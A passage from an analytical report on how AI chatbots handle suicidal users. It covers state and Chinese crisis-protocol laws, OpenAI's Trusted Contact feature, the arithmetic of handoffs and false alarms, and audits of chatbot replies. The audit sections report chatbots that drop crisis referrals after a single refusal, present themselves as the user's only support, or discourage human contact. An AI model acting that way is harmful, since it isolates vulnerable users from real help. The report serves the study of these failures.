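Colorado might supply some of the missing detail, because its annual report must include any extra measures the attorney general considers necessary to judge whether the safeguards work. On August 11, 2026, the attorney general's office proposed rules to clarify the law, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. A useful rule would have clinicians label a sample of real conversations and require each company to publish how many suicidal users its detector missed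 and how many users it flagged who were not suicidal.

### Do the laws encourage defensive referrals?

Miers and Yeh expect liability to make chatbots refer users to 988 reflexively and end conversations abruptly, which they warn can leave users feeling more ashamed and hopeless. They point to social media companies, which responded to regulatory pressure by hiding or banning discussions of suicide. The people having those discussions often moved to places with less oversight and support.

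Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* compares chatbot liability to the liability online services faced before Section 230. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as legally responsible for its users' posts because it moderated them, so a service that ignored its message boards would have been safer from lawsuits. Congress removed that penalty the next year with Section 230, and Miers and Yeh suggest similar legal protection for companies that try to improve how chatbots support people in distress.

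The comparison is a stronger objection to the undertaking claims in the OpenAI suits than to SB 243. Under those claims, a company may increase its exposure by monitoring users. SB 243 requires every operator it covers to have a protocol, so a company can't escape the law by ignoring suicide. Techdirt also overstates the law when it describes liability for any conversation later linked to harm. A plaintiff must show that the company violated the statute and that the violation caused an injury.

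Hanson points out that the laws also set no threshold at which a chatbot must end a conversation, so it can give the hotline number, ask what has happened and keep talking.

Even so, the laws encourage companies to refer too often. A company may be sued if a missed referral leads to an injury, but it faces no penalty for an unnecessary one. Some lawyers also read the laws more strictly than the text requires. Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* tells clients that Washington prohibits companion chatbots from discussing suicide, but the statute requires reasonable measures against content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it. A company that followed the firm's summary could build the kind of hard stop that Miers and Yeh fear, even though Washington law doesn't require one.

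Supporters of the laws point to how little protection users had before. An analysis for the California Legislature said that companion chatbots had few meaningful safeguards even though some had encouraged users to harm themselves. Families made the same case. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter Juliana died by suicide in 2023 after using Character.AI's chatbots, asked Colorado lawmakers for protections for minors. Crisis workers have also supported the laws. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps* describes the lack of crisis safeguards as a public health problem. Lines for Life runs a youth crisis line, so it knows better than most what happens when a suicidal teenager reaches a person. It also has an interest in the result, because Oregon's law lets chatbots refer people under 25 to a service of that kind.

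Oregon's law contains the best reply to the argument about defensive referrals. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving the 988 number, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention" that the operator has designed using clinical best practices and expertise. Just repeating the number would be hard to defend under that rule. The law imposes this requirement without shielding companies from liability.

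Referrals do help some people. Among Lifeline callers who weren't already in treatment, about a quarter followed a counsellor's referral to health care. A phone number on a screen is probably less effective than a counsellor's referral, but it takes almost no effort to display and some people will use it. Referrals do harm when they replace the conversation, and a good law would discourage that.

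The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* proposes a compromise in which companies that adopted certain protocols, including one for referring suicidal users to a crisis service, would have a defence against most claims under the law. This would reward companies that comply in good faith and make their obligations clearer. But it would also make giving a hotline number an even safer choice for companies than it is now. A defence that depended on how the chatbot performed in independent tests would give companies a better reason to improve it.

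Nobody appears to have compared chatbots' replies before and after SB 243 took effect, so the size of the defensive effect is unknown. The annual reports won't show it either, because they include the number of referrals but not whether the conversation continued.

### Congress and pre-emption

Congress could pre-empt, or override, these laws with a federal statute. In 2025 it came close to imposing a moratorium on state AI regulation, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told advisers to draft legislation that would pre-empt many of them, with an exception for child safety.

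An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so companies still have to follow SB 243 unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. The child-safety exception might not protect the whole law, because its crisis protocol covers adults as well as minors. A federal law could override that protocol while leaving SB 243's special rules for minors in place.

The best-known federal bill is the GUARD Act, which would ban companies from providing companion chatbots to minors. Senators introduced it in October 2025, but it had not reached the Senate floor by spring 2026, according to the ABA Journal. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* describes comprehensive federal legislation as stalled while states adopt increasingly similar rules. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a national crisis-protocol law or a law that pre-empts state rules.

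### China's rule on human takeover

China considered a much more demanding rule. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft measures on human-like AI services. If a user clearly raised suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the provider would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the takeover logistically complicated and cited the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a user who thinks a sensitive conversation is private may become more distressed if a stranger suddenly joins it.

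Staffing would also be hard for a service as large as ChatGPT. If 1.2 million users a week each needed half an hour with a person, the company would need about 15,000 staff doing only this for 40 hours a week.

The final measures, which took effect on July 15, 2026, dropped the takeover requirement. According to City-Yuwa's complete Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the service must instead produce calming content and encourage users to seek help if they show extreme emotions. If a user is clearly in a life-threatening situation, such as carrying out a suicide attempt, the provider must intervene with suitable assistance and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

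The draft required only minors and elderly people to name a guardian or emergency contact when they registered, but the final text requires providers to collect this kind of information from users in general. That gives the provider someone to call, but a user who chose a chatbot to avoid burdening their family may give a false name or stop confiding. The measures also have no provision for cases where the contact is part of the danger.

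China's rules only partly cover general-purpose chatbots. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says that question-answering services and work assistants are exempt if they don't provide ongoing emotional interaction. An assistant that comforts the same user every night could lose that exemption. If someone is harmed, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), roughly what New York could demand for two days of violations. Chinese authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which probably matters more to a large company than the fine.

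### Which crisis-line duties the laws borrow

American lawmakers have taken the referral from crisis-line practice and left out most of what the 988 Lifeline's counsellors do before and after it.

| Crisis-line duty | State laws | China's final measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask directly about suicide | Not required; the operator must detect what users express | Not required |
| Assess the person's safety | Evidence-based detection or measurement in five states, but no full assessment | Identify users in extreme situations |
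| Engage actively and make a safety plan | Not required by name; clinical best practice may call for it in Connecticut and Oregon | Calm the user and encourage them to seek help |
| Involve someone close to the person | Not required | Contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Send emergency services as a last resort | Not required | Not required by name |
| Confirm that help arrived | Not required | Not required |
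| Have a supervisor available and review serious cases | Not required; Washington allows human-mediated responses | Staff and emergency procedures, but no clinical supervisor |

Some of these omissions are sensible. A duty to send the police, for example, would bring all the problems of involuntary dispatch. It is harder to see why the laws don't require a chatbot to ask a follow-up question, which it could do without staff or the user's address.

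Oregon's law comes closest to requiring a chatbot to ask about suicide, because a clinician could testify that best practice includes asking and making a safety plan. But the law defines the chatbots it covers narrowly and may exclude ChatGPT. California's SB 243 probably covers ChatGPT but requires little beyond a referral and a protocol against harmful content.

Connecticut's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, defines the chatbots it covers broadly and requires their makers to use clinical best practice when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts. It may therefore be the first American statute to require the maker of a general-purpose chatbot to do more than give a suicidal adult a phone number. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so what the duty means in practice will depend on which cases that office brings.

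## OpenAI's Trusted Contact and the handoff to a human

In May 2026, OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature for adults. If a user may be suicidal, OpenAI's staff can alert a friend or relative the user chose in advance. This goes further than giving the user a phone number, and no American law required it. A 988 counsellor does something similar when asking a caller's relative to step in.

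### How an alert reaches a friend

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how users can name a trusted contact in their ChatGPT settings. They can name only one person, who must be an adult. That person receives an invitation that explains the role and has a week to accept. If they decline or don't respond in time, the user can choose someone else. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the feature covers personal accounts only, so it won't help someone who confides in ChatGPT through an employer's business account.

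Months later, Nadia tells ChatGPT that she is planning to end her life, and software flags the conversation. ChatGPT warns her that OpenAI may notify Sam, urges her to contact him herself, and suggests ways to start that conversation. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses what she wrote, and OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. If the reviewers find a serious safety concern, Sam gets a short alert by email, text message, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app.

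The alert first tells Sam that Nadia "may be going through a difficult time", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*. When he opens the details, he learns that she discussed suicide, but he doesn't see anything she wrote.

Warning Nadia first is a good idea because she can call Sam before anyone else tells him. She also learns that strangers may read the conversation. OpenAI promises that if a user gets no warning, it won't send the conversation for human review or notify the contact. The drawback is that Nadia can remove Sam from her settings at any time, perhaps even during the hour when reviewers are deciding whether to alert him.

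An hour is also far too long if Nadia has already harmed herself. The 988 Lifeline recommends asking about that in the first five minutes for this reason. OpenAI tells users that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service and that they shouldn't rely on it alone for safety.

Those warnings would help OpenAI if Nadia died and her family argued that the company had undertaken to protect her, since it said only that it "may" notify Sam. The family's case would be stronger if a reviewer had read about her plan and carelessly dismissed it, because OpenAI would then have taken on a task and done it badly.

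### What the contact has to do

OpenAI leaves most of a gatekeeper's work to Sam. Its *Being someone's trusted contact* advises him to ask Nadia plainly whether she is thinking about ending her life and whether she might act on those thoughts today. He should let her talk, avoid making her feel guilty, and offer to call a crisis line with her. If he can't reach her, he can try someone else who might be able to check on her. If she may be in immediate danger, he should call emergency services.

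Like the coach who helped Luis, Sam knows the person and can take her to help himself.

But he has only a web page to guide him, while a basic gatekeeper has at least an hour of training. He also can't tell from the alert whether Nadia described a plan for tonight. Keeping the transcript private is reasonable, since she may have written about Sam. OpenAI could still let users agree in advance to share one more fact, such as whether the reviewer thought the danger was immediate. That would help Sam decide whether to phone her after work or leave at once.

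OpenAI's published procedure ends with the alert. A 988 center that sends responders must confirm that they reached the person, and must try again if they didn't. OpenAI could copy part of this with little effort by asking Sam to confirm that he has spoken to Nadia, and by encouraging her to name a second contact in case he doesn't answer.

### How many people use it

OpenAI has reported "good adoption" of Trusted Contact without giving a number, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). It doesn't appear to have published how many alerts it has sent or what happened afterwards, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the feature has helped anyone.

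The feature is also easy to miss. ChatGPT had never mentioned it to NPR's reporter, who used the chatbot, or to her editor. A colleague opened a new account and saw no mention of it during setup. When she asked about it in voice mode, where the feature doesn't work, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT may recommend Trusted Contact in a typed conversation when it detects suicidal distress.

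By then it may be too late, because the contact has to accept before OpenAI can alert them. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that offering the feature to everyone before an emergency would be ideal.

Some evidence suggests that people at risk want Trusted Contact. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside ran focus groups with people who had lived with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts, and they asked for a way to name someone while they were thinking clearly. But they came from peer support groups, so they had already told other people about their thoughts. Sophie Rottenberg confided only in ChatGPT, and it is hard to guess whom she would have named. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expects people who have never told anyone to be more reluctant to name a contact, since seriously suicidal people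 often believe they are a burden.

### Parental alerts for teenagers

Trusted Contact grew out of the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, trained reviewers can notify the parent about possible acute distress without sharing the conversation. OpenAI may also notify parents if it bans the teenager's account over conversations about violence (*Parental controls in ChatGPT*). In August 2026, the company added alerts about eating disorders (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

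These alerts performed poorly in independent testing. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Some of the conversations lasted up to an hour, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), an insider's account of the same project. The wider testing produced four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

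OpenAI replied that the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work. Alerts can take several hours to activate after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too soon, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report of a Reuters story. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert.

A dozen or so staged accounts can't show how often alerts fail for real families. But OpenAI's explanation is still worrying, because a parent who links an account after a frightening conversation may get no alerts until the next day. The testers suspect that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what the teenager writes. If they are right, the system is likely to miss a teenager's first disclosure, when a parent is least likely to know about the problem.

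A teenager's alert also goes to a parent, who may be part of the problem. An adult can choose a friend instead.

### Whether OpenAI calls the police about suicide

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. A month later, it wrote in *Introducing parental controls* that it was working out when to contact emergency services about a teenager whose life was in imminent danger and whose parents it couldn't reach. Its April 2026 policy describes directing suicidal users to emergency help in the most serious cases, which leaves them to make contact themselves.

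OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a change since, so the 2025 rule probably still applies to adults. The company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026), but it gave no earlier figure for comparison.

Under a policy that took effect in January 2026, OpenAI (2026) may also give officials a user's data if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. If Sam couldn't find Nadia and called the police, they could ask OpenAI for information that might help locate her.

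Given the harms of involuntary dispatch, it makes sense to leave the first decision to someone who knows Nadia. But if she had named no contact and told ChatGPT that she had already made an attempt, OpenAI's rule would leave it entirely to her to call an ambulance. The rule should have an exception for attempts in progress.

### What the other companies do

As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that reported suicidal users to the police or connected them directly to human support. The companies they compared relied on crisis referrals and differed mainly in how much else their chatbots offered.

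| Company | Response to a suicidal user, as of February 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A classifier triggers a crisis banner in Claude |
| Google | Gemini redirects high-risk prompts to crisis resources without continuing the conversation |
| Meta | Developers who use its Llama models can add a classifier that blocks replies, or show a banner |
| xAI | Grok shares crisis resources, reportedly inconsistently |
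| OpenAI | ChatGPT gives crisis resources and may offer grounding exercises, which direct attention to the user's surroundings |

Google's written policy amounts to a hard stop. Meta leaves much of the decision to other companies, which can turn the safeguards off. None of the practices compared here involved alerting someone the adult user had chosen, so Trusted Contact went further than the policies of OpenAI's competitors had a few months earlier.

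In March 2026, Partnership on AI held a workshop on the subject with more than 50 people, including clinicians, people who had lived through suicidal crises, and staff from the leading AI companies. Its paper *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* later listed effective handoffs to real-world care among the industry's main challenges, especially when users would rather keep talking to the AI. Although the companies helped identify this problem, most of their published responses still leave users to make contact alone.

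### Six kinds of handoff

A company could connect a suicidal user to another person in at least six ways. The table starts with the one that requires the least from the company.

| Handoff | Consent | Location | Staff and agreements | Outside the United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotline number | None | Country | None | A current list of local lines |
| One-tap call, text or chat | The user taps | Country | None | The same list, where lines exist |
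| Named contact | The user and the contact agree in advance | None | Reviewers | Reviewers who know the user's language |
| Live transfer to a crisis line | The user agrees at the time | Enough to choose the right line | The line's counsellors, and an agreement with the line | A separate agreement with each country's lines |
| Counsellors employed by the company | The user agrees to talk to one | Country, and an address in an emergency | Counsellors and supervisors at all hours | Counsellors in many languages, under local rules |
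| Emergency services | The user's if possible | A precise address | Reviewers, a supervisor and links to local dispatchers | Different dispatchers and laws in each country |

Saltz and Leibowicz describe David Goldberg and Peter Huxley's model of how people reach psychiatric care, in which a person has to get past several filters, including recognition of the problem, disclosure, referral and access to care. A user who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts has passed the disclosure filter, at least with a machine. A hotline number provides a referral but does little to improve access, since the user still has to call, wait for an answer and explain everything again.

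A one-tap call removes one of those steps and costs little, so it should be the minimum. But the person still has to start again with a stranger. A live transfer would be the closest a chatbot could come to a warm handoff. The chatbot could stay in the conversation until a counsellor joined and, if the user agreed, pass on a short summary.

The evidence that warm handoffs work better than plain referrals is promising but indirect, because it comes from adolescents with depression and anxiety. Suicidal adults who deliberately chose to talk to a chatbot may respond differently. No published trial appears to have tested a live transfer from a general-purpose chatbot to a person.

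For an adult in the United States who is suicidal but has not made an attempt, a live transfer looks like the best option to test first. It brings in a trained person within minutes, even if the user hasn't planned ahead or has no friend to name. A named contact comes second because it depends on that person answering, though they can keep helping after the crisis. The two would work well together.

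If the company employed its own counsellors, it would not need agreements with crisis lines, but it would be building a crisis service, with all the supervision that the 988 policy requires. This option makes more sense in countries with no reliable crisis line. Emergency services are the last choice except during a suicide attempt, when they take priority.

A live transfer exposes the user to 988's policy on involuntary dispatch, so the chatbot should explain that policy before the user agrees. Some users would then refuse, but hiding the policy could destroy their trust in both the chatbot and 988.

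### Whether crisis lines could take the calls

People contacted 988 more than 25 million times in roughly its first four years, an average of about 120,000 contacts a week. Current volume is probably higher, and ChatGPT could add many more contacts.

Suppose 1.5 million ChatGPT users are at risk in a week and 15% of them are in the United States. If a third of those 225,000 people accepted a transfer, 988 would get 75,000 extra contacts a week, more than 60% above its average. The true increase could be much lower, since nobody knows how many would accept and some already contact 988 on their own.

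The 988 network would struggle to absorb large numbers of users sent by a chatbot. Many crisis centers already have staffing problems, and 988 depends heavily on public money, including a $255 million federal award to its administrator. A company that sent so many users there would be shifting the cost of its own safety measures onto taxpayers and local centers. An agreement should therefore require the company to pay for extra counsellors. It should also settle what the chatbot does when no counsellor is free, because a suicidal person who finally agrees to talk to someone and then has to wait may be worse off than before.

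### The arithmetic of false alarms

Trusted Contact relies on people to check the software's flags. The number of reviewers needed depends on the detector's sensitivity (the share of at-risk users it flags) and its specificity (the share of other users it does not flag).

The Youth AI Safety Institute quotes OpenAI's figure of 1 billion weekly users. Suppose 0.15% of them, or 1.5 million people, are at risk. A detector with 90% sensitivity would flag 1.35 million of those people. If its specificity is 99.5%, it would also wrongly flag 0.5% of the other 998.5 million users, or almost 5 million people. In total, it would flag about 6.3 million people a week, and only 21% of the flags would be right.

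Reading those conversations at five minutes each takes about 529,000 hours a week, so the company needs about 15,000 reviewers who each read for 35 hours. Without reviewers, nearly four out of five alerts would go to the friends of people who were not at risk.

Raising the threshold for a flag reduces the work but misses more people. The error rates below are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its actual rates.

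| Sensitivity and specificity | Users flagged a week | Flags that are right | At-risk users missed | Reviewers needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% and 99.5% | 6.3 million | 21% | 150,000 | 15,100 |
| 60% and 99.95% | 1.4 million | 64% | 600,000 | 3,300 |
| 30% and 99.99% | 550,000 | 82% | 1,050,000 | 1,300 |

At the strictest setting, reviewers would spend most of their time on people who need help, but the software would miss seven in ten such people. A strict detector works best on people who state their plans directly, so it is likely to miss those who hint and those whose language or culture it handles badly. These people are not necessarily at lower risk than the ones it catches. OpenAI says it has trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs across a conversation, which may help with hints, but a guarded person who has already decided to die may give very few.

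Asking flagged users directly about suicide could work better than raising the threshold. Suppose the chatbot asked everyone flagged at the first setting, and the answers cleared nine out of ten false alarms, but one in ten of the flagged users at risk denied it. About 1.7 million flags would remain, 71% of them correct. The system would need about 4,100 reviewers and would miss 285,000 people at risk, less than half as many as the middle setting in the table. These rates are guesses too, but a crisis counsellor would ask the question anyway.

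OpenAI can manage with a "small team" partly because Trusted Contact is optional. If 1% of users had enrolled and they resembled other users, the loosest detector would produce about 63,000 flags a week, enough work for roughly 150 reviewers. If half of all users enrolled, OpenAI would need more than 7,500 reviewers. Wilcox's advice to offer the feature to everyone is sound, but if many users enrolled, OpenAI would face pressure to raise the threshold or let reviews take longer than an hour unless it hired many more people.

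### Privacy and the risk that people stop confiding

Human review reduces users' privacy even when it works as intended. In the illustration with 1% enrolment, reviewers would read the conversations of about 50,000 people a week who were not at risk. Some would be novelists, grieving relatives or people who had written a dark joke. They would at least have chosen to enrol and received a warning, unlike users whose conversations OpenAI reviews for threats of violence.

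The contact also gives up some privacy. OpenAI holds their name and contact details even if they have never used ChatGPT. It may share this information with the authorities where the law requires it or where OpenAI considers sharing necessary for safety.

A more serious worry is that monitored users will stop talking about suicide. No study appears to have measured this for chatbots. Indirect evidence suggests some effect, since Saltz and Leibowicz report that many people don't disclose suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalization. Al-Sibai described an angry reaction to OpenAI's police referrals. This shows that users dislike monitoring, but people often keep using products whose privacy rules annoy them.

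Even a small effect could matter. If 5% of the 1.5 million at-risk users stopped confiding in ChatGPT, that would be 75,000 people, while at 1% enrolment the loosest detector would correctly flag only 13,500 a week. These outcomes aren't equivalent, because an alert might save someone's life, and a person who stops confiding in ChatGPT might talk to a friend instead. But a company that counted only its alerts would miss the people who stopped confiding.

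Trusted Contact is less likely to discourage people from speaking openly than a rule that sent their conversations to the police, because users decide whether to enrol and whom to name, and they get a warning before any alert. An enrolled user could still learn from the warnings which words to avoid next time.

To learn whether Trusted Contact affects how often users mention suicidal thoughts, OpenAI could offer it prominently to a randomly chosen half of new adult users and compare the two groups. It could also ask users and contacts who agree to take part whether they spoke after an alert and whether the user then got help.

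## Tests of how chatbots respond to suicidal users

Researchers know much more about what chatbots say to suicidal users than about what those users do next. Nearly all of the tests use invented users because it would be unethical to test a chatbot on people in crisis.

### From single questions to conversations

In 2025, Ryan McBain's team tested three chatbots with 30 questions about suicide that experts had sorted by risk. The team asked each chatbot every question 100 times, collecting 9,000 replies in total, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones. Ortutay (2025) reported that the chatbots were inconsistent on less extreme questions, where a bad answer could still harm someone. Petrova (2025) noted in *AI chatbots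 give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* that ChatGPT also gave an outdated hotline number instead of 988.

A test like this checks whether a chatbot withholds dangerous information. It can't show how the chatbot treats a person over time, because each conversation ends after one reply.

Judd and colleagues tested longer conversations by having 43 therapists and trainees play suicidal clients who disclosed another risk factor, such as hopelessness or a past attempt, in each of seven messages. The same people then judged each reply on five points, including whether it named the risk, gave a specific resource and invited the client to keep talking. All 829 replies came from one open model, OLMo-2-32b, so the exact rates may not hold for ChatGPT or Claude.

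The model nearly always expressed empathy and suggested finding support. It named a specific resource in only 41% of replies and invited the client to keep talking in 14%. These invitations became rarer as the client disclosed more, which a client could easily read as rejection. The estimated chance of an invitation was 5% when the first message disclosed past self-harm and 0.8% when the seventh did.

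Companies report large improvements since then. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1 (cited in Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026, *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*). But the company decides what counts as appropriate in figures like these.

### What chatbots do when the user refuses help

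The most informative test of crisis referrals is Nepal and colleagues' September 2026 audit. They held 150 scripted conversations with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies, 2,550 in total. The user opened each conversation by expressing a wish to be dead (level 1 on the Columbia scale), active thoughts of suicide (level 2), or an intent to act (level 4 or 5).

Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user turned it down, for example by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. This continued until a reply contained no referral or the user had refused ten times. The user then sent ten lines about medieval history to see whether the chatbot would bring up help again.

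Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. Nearly all of these referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line. All 17 chatbots would therefore do well under a law that requires only a first referral.

Nepal and colleagues measured persistence, the number of times a user refused outside help and the chatbot still recommended it. The average ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. With eight of the chatbots, a single refusal was enough to end the referrals in half or more of the conversations. In one such conversation, the user said they might want to kill themselves, and Claude Opus 5 gave several crisis lines. When the user declined, the chatbot promised that it was "not going anywhere". In the same reply, it asked a question about safety but did not mention outside help again.

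The table shows seven of the chatbots. The first and last columns give shares of conversations, and the middle two give shares of the replies that followed a refusal.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Asked about safety | Advised moving means of suicide out of reach | Referred again after the change of subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 99.3% |
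| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 97.3% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 99.2% | 83.2% | 54.7% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0.0% | 98.4% | 66.1% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 28.9% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the referral most persistently but did little else. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, came closest to what a counsellor does, because it kept recommending help, asked about safety and gave practical advice. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral almost immediately but returned to it in three-quarters of conversations after the user changed the subject, so its low persistence score understates how much it encouraged users to seek help.

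Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 173 (2.0%) included a question about why the user was refusing it. In some others, the chatbot guessed at the reason and responded to it, for instance by pointing out that a service was free and confidential. That may help a person worried about cost, but not one afraid of the police.

The seriousness of the disclosure also made little difference to how long chatbots persisted. They kept recommending help through an average of 4.27 refusals when the user had disclosed an intent to act, compared with 3.01 when the user had only wished to be dead. Seriousness mattered more after the change of subject, when chatbots recommended help again in 68.4% of the conversations about intent and 40.0% of those about a wish to be dead.

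Nepal and colleagues tested five pairs of older and newer chatbot versions, and the newer one persisted less in every pair. Most of the decline comes from OpenAI's two pairs, where persistence fell by about half. Persistence was already close to zero in both Claude pairs. In the Gemini pair, the average fell only from 9.94 to 9.33, and more than half of that drop came from blank replies that ended the count early. There is no sign in these results that chatbots are getting better at handling a refusal.

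Chatbots that stopped referring sooner also presented themselves more often as the user's source of support. The correlation was −0.80, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship. This is probably the most worrying result for someone who already confides only in a chatbot, but it is also one of the least certain, because coding this behaviour takes a lot of judgment. When several AI models coded a common sample of replies, the model used in the study labelled 35.0% of them as showing the behaviour, while Claude Opus 5 labelled 14.5%. The script also encouraged the behaviour, because in the second refusal the user told the chatbot that it was the only one they could talk to.

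### How far to trust the audit

The scripted user declined in the same words every time, whereas real people give reasons for refusing, change their minds or get angry. Nepal and colleagues also tested the chatbots through a programming interface, without the instructions and safety layers that companies add to their apps. In the Claude app, a crisis banner might appear beside a reply that contains no referral. In ChatGPT, the same conversation might lead to a Trusted Contact alert. App users may therefore get more help than the audit found.

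Software also did most of the judging. One model checked during each conversation whether a reply contained a referral, and a second model coded all the replies afterwards. Their results for referrals matched 98.6% of the time, so the persistence figures are fairly reliable. For the other behaviours, one researcher checked 100 replies and agreed with 90.9% of the second model's judgments.

Chatbots asked about safety in 72.6% of first replies, but the coding instructions count any question about the user's state, including how they feel, as a safety question. The share of replies that asked about suicide itself, as a 988 counsellor has to, may be much lower.

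High persistence isn't always good, either. The count ended at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot that paused to ask why the user was reluctant could score zero, even though the coach did that with Luis. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

### Asking about suicide and noticing hints

VERA-MH is an open-source test in which one AI model plays a person at some level of suicide risk and another grades the chatbot on five points: detecting possible risk, confirming it, guiding the user to human care, being supportive, and respecting the limits of AI. To pass on confirming risk, the chatbot must ask at least one clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts or safety.

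*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the software grades conversations as clinicians would. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with three clinicians rating each conversation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the software's agreement with their consensus was 0.81.

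The clinicians almost never faulted a chatbot for failing to notice risk. But in 53.3% of their ratings on confirming risk, they judged that the chatbot had failed to find out whether the user was suicidal or unsafe, and classed that failure as potentially very harmful. This is disappointing, because a chatbot can ask about suicide using only the conversation.

All of the researchers and raters work for Spring Health, a mental health company that could benefit if general-purpose chatbots look unsafe. The test is public, so others can check it. Its software graders missed 15% to 23% of the failures that clinicians agreed were potentially very harmful, so they are too unreliable to certify that a chatbot is safe, though they are still useful for comparing chatbots.

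The clinicians also disagreed more sharply than the score of 0.77 suggests. When two of them differed, the most common split was between best practice and a high potential for harm. Peart and colleagues describe another study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because they prioritized safety, engagement and cultural context differently. In a lawsuit, both the family and OpenAI could probably find an expert to support their view of the proper reply.

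Many users never state their distress as plainly as the scripted users in tests do. Peart and colleagues worked with three mental health support workers on more than 7,400 conversations about everyday tasks, such as cooking or texting a friend. The user mentioned five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in one message or one at a time over 21 messages. None was an explicit crisis, such as a suicide plan.

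GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard in 59% of conversations when the signs appeared together, but in only 3% when the user spread them out. Claude Opus 5's rate fell much less, from 97% to 87%. The standard was demanding, and GPT-5.5 did suggest some kind of support in 71% of the conversations where the signs were spread out. But the support workers expected nearly the same response in both cases, and most of the chatbots responded far more weakly when the signs were spread out.

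Claude Opus 5 did best at noticing distress, but in the refusal audit it was among the quickest to drop a referral. A company could make the same chatbot look very safe or careless by publishing only one kind of test.

### From suicidal thoughts to a plan

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared companion chatbots with general-purpose ones. The team, mostly from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, collected 960 conversations through the public interfaces, so its results are closer to what users see than the refusal audit's. An AI model played six characters, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, who were either having suicidal thoughts or planning to act on them. Another model looked for nine kinds of harmful reply, including discouraging contact with other people and taking the place of professional care.

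| Product | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Character.AI, three characters | 85.0% to 92.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The worst result came from a Character.AI character presented as a therapist. The companion products also made far fewer crisis referrals than the general-purpose chatbots, with coverage of 5.4% compared with 82.9%. But Grok, a general-purpose chatbot, did about as badly as the companions, so general-purpose chatbots are not necessarily better.

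A suicide plan calls for a more urgent response than suicidal thoughts alone. When the user had a plan, GPT-5.5's share of conversations with at least five harmful instances fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65.0% to 100.0%. In the companion products, replies that took the place of professional care rose from about two to almost six per conversation.

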